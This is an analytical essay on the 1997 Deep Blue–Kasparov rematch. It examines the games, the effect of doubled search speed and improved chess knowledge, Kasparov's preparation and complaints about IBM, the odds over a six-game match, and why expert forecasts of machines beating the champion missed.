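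Schaeffer and Plaat thought the move was less mysterious. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on it instead of the usual three, and in that time its search had found that the queen move would give Kasparov good play in return for the material. As with the pawn sacrifice of 1996, the machine had calculated a move that people attributed to judgement. But its search could not look far enough ahead to see everything. Analysts on the internet soon found that Kasparov had resigned in a position where he could apparently have forced a draw by perpetual check. His team waited until lunch the next day to tell him.

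By Monday night Newborn was saying the contest had everyone guessing. On Tuesday The Christian Science Monitor reported that some people in the chess world wondered whether the odds now favoured the machine. At 1–1, a player 120 points stronger would still have had a 72 per cent chance of winning the match, so the score alone did not justify such a large change in expectations. But Deep Blue had won the second game by slow manoeuvring, which most forecasters had thought it could not do, and that was a good reason to doubt that Kasparov was 120 points stronger.

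Three draws followed, and in each the experts watching had expected Kasparov to do better. As in their forecasts for the match, they underestimated how hard Deep Blue was to beat. In the third game, many thought Deep Blue's position was nearly critical before Kasparov gave up a pawn and lost his advantage. In the fourth, he reached an endgame that looked winning but missed at least one win. In the fifth, several grandmasters and the commentators thought he would win, but Deep Blue let his pawn advance and secured the draw with a series of checks.

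Kasparov's mood was changing too. After the third game, he suggested that people might have chosen the machine's moves in the second game. The suggestion infuriated Campbell. After the fourth, Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov looked beaten, although the score was level. Viswanathan Anand complained that Kasparov was treating Deep Blue "like God". Before the fifth game, IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, described the match as "the strongest player versus Gary Kasparov". *The Week in Chess 131* (Crowther, 1997) includes both remarks.

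The sixth game lasted 19 moves. On his seventh, Kasparov made a pawn move that was a known mistake, because it allowed White to sacrifice a knight for a crushing attack. Deep Blue made the sacrifice at once. Schaeffer and Plaat believed that Kasparov had played two moves in the wrong order, and Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer coach, also called it a slip. But Michael Khodarkovsky, another adviser, told the New York Times before the position collapsed that the move was a gamble that the computer would avoid giving up material. Kasparov agreed in an interview that ChessBase published in 2018. He said he had expected the machine to retreat its knight, because computers did not sacrifice a piece without a concrete gain in sight, and had not known that the sacrifice was in its opening book. This explanation is more likely, because Khodarkovsky gave it before he knew how the game would end.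 If it is right, Kasparov lost the deciding game because he wrongly predicted how a computer would play.

The result amazed the grandmasters who were there, but many of them did not raise their opinion of the machine much. Lev Alburt, a former American champion, had said that a hundred grandmasters could beat it, and he offered to bet $10,000 on Boris Gulko, who was not among the world's top 50. Robert Hyatt, the programmer of Cray Blitz, saw no logic in the claim that Kasparov's rivals would easily beat a machine that had just beaten Kasparov. Deep Blue's score against Kasparov corresponded to a rating of 2,852, but Crowther guessed its real strength at 2,650 to 2,700, and Malcolm Pein, who had watched the match in New York, also said about 2,700. A rating of 2,700 would put Deep Blue 120 points below Kasparov's record rating, where most forecasters had placed it, and would have given Kasparov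 about a one in eleven chance of losing the match.

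## Why the 1997 forecasts missed

If Deep Blue's real strength was about 2,700, Kasparov was still the stronger player and the experts who picked him were unlucky. They underestimated the machine if it had caught up with him. Six games are too few to show which is true, but IBM's changes, Kasparov's preparation and later programs' results against the best players provide further evidence.

### What doubling the speed was worth

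Forecasters knew before the match that Deep Blue was about twice as fast as in 1996. Herbert Simon, who had made the oldest of the failed forecasts, argued afterwards that the extra speed mattered little. He and Toshinori Munakata, a computer scientist at Cleveland State University, made the case in their half of the two-part article by Seirawan and colleagues. They estimated that, after pruning, Deep Blue considered an average of four or five moves at each ply. If b is that number, doubling the speed deepens the search by

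extra plies = log 2 / log b

This comes to 0.5 of a ply if b is 4 and 0.43 if b is 5.

How much the extra speed raised the machine's rating depends on how many points each extra ply of search added, and nobody knew that for so strong a machine. The table starts from the 120-point lead implied by Kasparov's 4–2 win in 1996 and subtracts the gain from speed under three assumptions. The lowest allows for the possibility that the old rule of 200 points per ply no longer held at the top of the rating scale. The middle one is Monty Newborn's estimate that doubling the speed added at least 60 points.

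| Assumption | Gain from speed | Kasparov's remaining lead | His average score over six games |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ply is worth 50–70 points | 22–35 | 85–98 | 3.7–3.8 |
| Doubling the speed is worth 60 points | 60 | 60 | 3.5 |
| A ply is worth 200 points | 86–100 | 20–34 | 3.2–3.3 |

Kasparov is still the favourite in every row, so picking him was reasonable given what the public knew about Deep Blue's speed. But most experts expected him to score at least four points again, which no row supports.

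Kasparov actually scored 2½ out of 6. Taken at face value, that makes Deep Blue 58 rating points stronger than him, an improvement of nearly 180 points since the Philadelphia match. Greater speed explains at most 100 of those points. The rest must have come from better chess knowledge, Kasparov playing below his usual strength, or luck.

### What the machine had learned

Simon and Munakata thought that most of the improvement came from chess knowledge. Deep Blue had a large opening book and a better evaluation function. They thought its most important gain was probably that it could recognise different kinds of position and weigh their features accordingly, so that a bishop might count for more with one arrangement of pawns than with another. They noted that Benjamin and Campbell claimed important advances in knowledge, and that every grandmaster watching had noticed a change in how the machine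 played.

Benjamin gave an example in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters*. A rook is stronger on a file (a column of the board) with no pawns in its way, and an exchange of pawns can open one. Deep Blue always made the exchange too early, because it gave the rook no extra value until the file was open. Benjamin noticed this, and Joe Hoane turned his observations into code so that the machine would value the rook in advance and delay the exchange. The team also tried to adapt a program that finds similarities in genetic patterns, hoping that Deep Blue could recognise positions resembling old grandmaster games. They gave up because a difference of one square can completely change a position.

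Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer coach, also concluded that Deep Blue's strength came from its programming. He and Kasparov had given Deep Blue's positions to Fritz, a commercial program running on a machine about 1,000 times less powerful. Fritz chose the same move within a minute or so about 80 per cent of the time. It found most of the other moves after six or eight hours, but never found perhaps 1 per cent.

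This is weaker evidence for special knowledge than Friedel thought. With a thousandth of the power, Fritz would have needed 50 hours to match three minutes of Deep Blue's calculation. Since Fritz found most of the difficult moves in far less time, those moves did not require knowledge that a commercial program lacked. Only the last 1 per cent of moves, or two or three in a match of about 260, points to something new.

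Vladimir Kramnik was even less impressed when he repeated the exercise for his own match against a computer, planned for 2001. In the foreword to Müller and Schaeffer's book, he wrote that Fritz on his laptop matched Deep Blue nine times out of ten when a move required deep calculation, and usually chose a slightly better move when it required judgement. This suggests that Deep Blue's chess knowledge was only a few years ahead of its time. It does not show that Fritz was already as good during the match, because programs had improved since 1997.

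Schaeffer and Plaat thought the evaluation function had improved the most, and reported that Gerry Tesauro, an IBM researcher known for a world-class backgammon program, had used neural networks to help tune it. The machine's builders, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, listed it in *Deep Blue* (2001) among the reasons for their success, along with the chess chip, the parallel hardware and the search extensions, which follow some lines of play further than others. Nobody has reliably estimated how many rating points the evaluation function added, and outsiders could not have done so before the match because IBM had released no games from the full machine.

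### The opponent Kasparov prepared for

Kasparov prepared for the kind of program he already knew. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, which *Time* published two weeks after the match, he wrote that he had relied on the usual anti-computer strategy of playing slowly and waiting for positional mistakes. The plan worked perfectly in the first game, "but never again for the rest of the match".

According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Kasparov had refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs. Seirawan called him poorly prepared and said he did not understand the machine's weaknesses. Specific evidence supports the criticism, although a loser's preparation nearly always looks poor afterwards.

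Doggers interviewed Kasparov for *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*. Malcolm Pein had told Doggers that Kasparov's team was convinced Deep Blue took its opening moves from ChessGenius, a popular commercial program. Pein said he was certain it did not, but the team asked him to buy them a copy anyway. Kasparov could not remember the program's name, but he remembered that the program retreated the knight in the critical position of the sixth game, and he expected Deep Blue to do the same.

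Kasparov's choice of openings did not help him. Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out that he lost both games with defences that his old rival Karpov liked to play. Kasparov had spent years studying how to play against these defences but had little experience of playing them himself. He told Doggers that he had tried to play from the back rows, like the cautious former champion Tigran Petrosian, and that this was not his style. He also noted that his only two losses came in the games with "normal" openings, so strange openings cannot be the whole explanation.

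Raymond Keene and others had picked Kasparov partly because they believed that computers planned poorly and that he had learned how to exploit this. Kasparov based his preparation on the same belief. It turned out to be out of date, so his strategy failed, and the forecasters had little reason to treat the result as bad luck.

Kasparov told Doggers that he had insisted on seeing Deep Blue's games before the rematch and that IBM had agreed. But the contract covered only games from official competitions, and the machine had not played any. He blamed himself for overlooking this restriction.

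### His complaints about IBM

Kasparov also objected to the way IBM ran the match. In *Time*, he complained that the company was player, organiser, arbitrator and sponsor at once. He wrote that it had arranged the venue to suit the machine and had not given him complete printouts of the machine's calculations. He found the atmosphere hostile, and it could affect only him. In the interview with Doggers, he added that Deep Blue had crashed during games and that after a restart he was in effect facing a new opponent. He also regretted agreeing to a schedule with no rest day between the fifth and sixth games.

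Schaeffer and Plaat accepted part of this. Although they did not doubt the officials' integrity, they thought it was fair to be concerned that IBM was paying everyone who was supposed to be impartial. But they noted that the same arrangement had not bothered Kasparov in 1996, when he won. Kasparov wrote that he had accepted the conditions and did not want to make excuses.

Kasparov suggested that people had helped the machine, but Chabris reported that the appeals committee and almost all independent observers considered this unfounded. Tan answered that Kasparov had "prepared to play against a computer", while IBM had programmed Deep Blue to play like a grandmaster.

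A later dispute concerned the knight sacrifice in the sixth game. Miguel Illescas, one of IBM's grandmasters, had said Benjamin told him to look at the position on the morning of the game. Kasparov asked why IBM's team would study an opening he had never played. Hsu and Benjamin said the sacrifice had been in the opening book for weeks, and when Doggers checked with Illescas, Illescas deferred to Benjamin.

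Kasparov eventually withdrew his most serious accusation, at least largely. He wrote in his 2017 book *Deep Thinking* that he had been wrong about the second game and owed the team an apology, according to a passage quoted in the chess forum thread *Deep Blue* (dkl, 2021). He explained that within five years, commercial programs on ordinary servers could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves. Yet he told Doggers that IBM had never properly explained the quiet bishop move, and that the machine's bugs always seemed to work in its favour.

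Strain on Kasparov is a much more plausible explanation than cheating. On 9 May, with the match level, Hartston (1997) wondered in *The big question a computer cannot ask* whether this was the player who had terrified the chess world for 12 years. After the fourth game, Kasparov had said he was too tired to work out a win. Hartston published this before the final collapse, so he was not making excuses for the result. Forecasters could have allowed for some of the strain, since everyone knew that only Kasparov could get tired.

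### What six games can prove

How often would a clearly stronger player lose such a match by chance? Suppose that Kasparov's 4–2 win in 1996 reflected the true difference in strength, and that in each game he had a 1/2 chance of winning, a 1/3 chance of drawing and a 1/6 chance of losing. He would then average four points out of six. Adding up all the possible sequences of six games gives

- a Kasparov win in 79.6 per cent of matches
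- a tie in 11.3 per cent
- a Deep Blue win in 9.1 per cent.

The draw rate is an assumption. If half the games ended in draws, as they did in New York, a player who averaged four points would lose only about 5 per cent of matches. The calculation also treats the games as independent, and they probably were not. Kasparov wrote that the second game had kept him from concentrating properly in the later games.

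Even so, the result does not show that the players were equal. Kasparov won one game, drew three and lost two. If a third of games were likely to be drawn, that record would be only 2.7 times as likely with equal players as with Kasparov a 4–2 favourite. Someone who had been 80 per cent sure that he was the 4–2 favourite, and otherwise thought the players equal, should still have been 60 per cent sure after the match. If half the games were likely to be drawn, the record would be 5.4 times as likely with equal players, and the same person should have been 43 per cent sure. The match should have made forecasters less confident that Kasparov was the stronger player, but how much less depends on the draw rate, which nobody knew.

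Several people who studied the games still thought Kasparov was stronger. Schaeffer and Plaat believed he had played the better chess but missed his chances. They did not think Deep Blue was yet better than the best humans, and suggested that Karpov's style might trouble it. Kramnik was "absolutely convinced" that Kasparov was much the stronger player and had lost his nerve. Kramnik had worked for Kasparov in 1995, so he was not neutral, but he had analysed every game of the match.

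David Levy (1997) took a middle position, ranking Deep Blue among the four best players in the world, with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand. On that view, Kasparov was a slight favourite, or perhaps Deep Blue's equal, and the forecasters were wrong mainly about the margin.

More games would have helped settle it. Kasparov challenged IBM to ten games that autumn. He wanted an independent organiser, all the prize money to go to the winner, and the records of ten Deep Blue games in advance. IBM turned him down and retired the machine. Kasparov told Doggers that he would probably have won, and that even a draw would have been a disaster for IBM.

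### When machines became stronger than the champion

Later matches suggest that machines did not clearly overtake the best humans until eight or nine years after Deep Blue's win. In 2002 Kramnik led Deep Fritz, a successor of the program on his laptop, after two wins and two draws. He then blundered a piece in the fifth game, and the match ended level. Kasparov drew his matches with Deep Junior and Deep Fritz in 2003 and said neither program was inferior to Deep Blue.

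The machines then pulled ahead. In June 2005 Hydra, which, like Deep Blue, used special hardware, beat the leading English grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½. Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz in 2006. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also puts the crossover in ratings in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2,902 on a Swedish list and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, stood at 2,851. The comparison is rough, because programs on that list mostly earned their ratings against each other, but it fits the match results.

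The accuracy of the timing forecasts depends on whether they are measured against Deep Blue's match win in 1997 or the crossover in ratings in 2006. The average answer in the 1989 Edmonton survey was 2005, which is eight years late for the match win but only one year early for the crossover. Levy's 1986 trend line pointed to 1994, three years early for the win and 12 years early for the crossover. Robert Hyatt's range of 2010 to 2020 is at least 13 years late for the win and at least four years late for the crossover.

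It is unclear which date the forecasts should be judged against. The survey question was when a program would "be able to defeat" the world champion. In the 1993 newsgroup thread to which Phelps contributed, Jay Whitley took this to mean when a computer would be demonstrably superior, while Hyatt, who had answered the survey, said he had been thinking of a match for the title. A forecaster who was sceptical about machine superiority could therefore be wrong about May 1997 and still be roughly right about what he had meant to predict.

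Trends in computer chess had made Deep Blue's 1997 win look less surprising. Levy (1997) compared the experts' guesses with extrapolations from the number of positions that programs examined per second and from the yearly rise in their playing strength. The day before the last game, Joseph Traub, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote that predictions based on the improvement in chess machines had pointed to the late 1990s, in a message that Farber circulated on a mailing list (*Deep Blue*, 1997).

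Many people doubted that chess programs would keep improving as they had. In a 2005 interview reprinted by Müller and Schaeffer, Murray Campbell recalled that people expected progress to tail off at a rating of about 2,200. When programs passed that level, people moved the expected slowdown to 2,400 and then to 2,500.

Campbell also said that Deep Blue's speed had put it several years ahead of personal computers, which helps to reconcile the two dates. Commercial programs improved fairly steadily, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to more than ten years of ordinary progress on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. A forecaster who watched only those programs would have expected them to play a close contest with the champion in the early 2000s, as they did. IBM reached that level sooner by building hundreds of special chips to play one opponent.

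Alejandro López-Ortiz, a computer scientist, had not allowed for that kind of effort. Before the match, he forecast that Kasparov would not lose to a machine in the twentieth century, provided Kasparov could study the machine's games against other grandmasters. In that case, López-Ortiz thought the Deep Blue team might beat the champion between 2000 and 2010.

After the match, López-Ortiz reprinted the forecast and gave two reasons for his mistake. He had thought that grandmasters' errors were nearly always deep, but computer analysis was finding many simple ones. He had also failed to foresee that the designers would try much harder as they got closer to beating the champion. His review is unusually useful because both reasons apply beyond this match. But he may have been too hard on himself, since Kasparov never saw the machine's games and the forecast's condition was therefore not met.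 López-Ortiz later made this point himself, noting that Kramnik had been given access to Deep Fritz before their match and had drawn it.

Kasparov now sees the loss as part of an inevitable change. In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*, Kasparov (2026) called himself the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose a job to a machine. In a Washington Post interview excerpted in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026), he said chess had turned out to be "relatively easy for machines" and attributed AI's progress to brute computing force. Two weeks after the match, he had thought the second game might mark a revolution in computer science worthy of a Nobel Prize.
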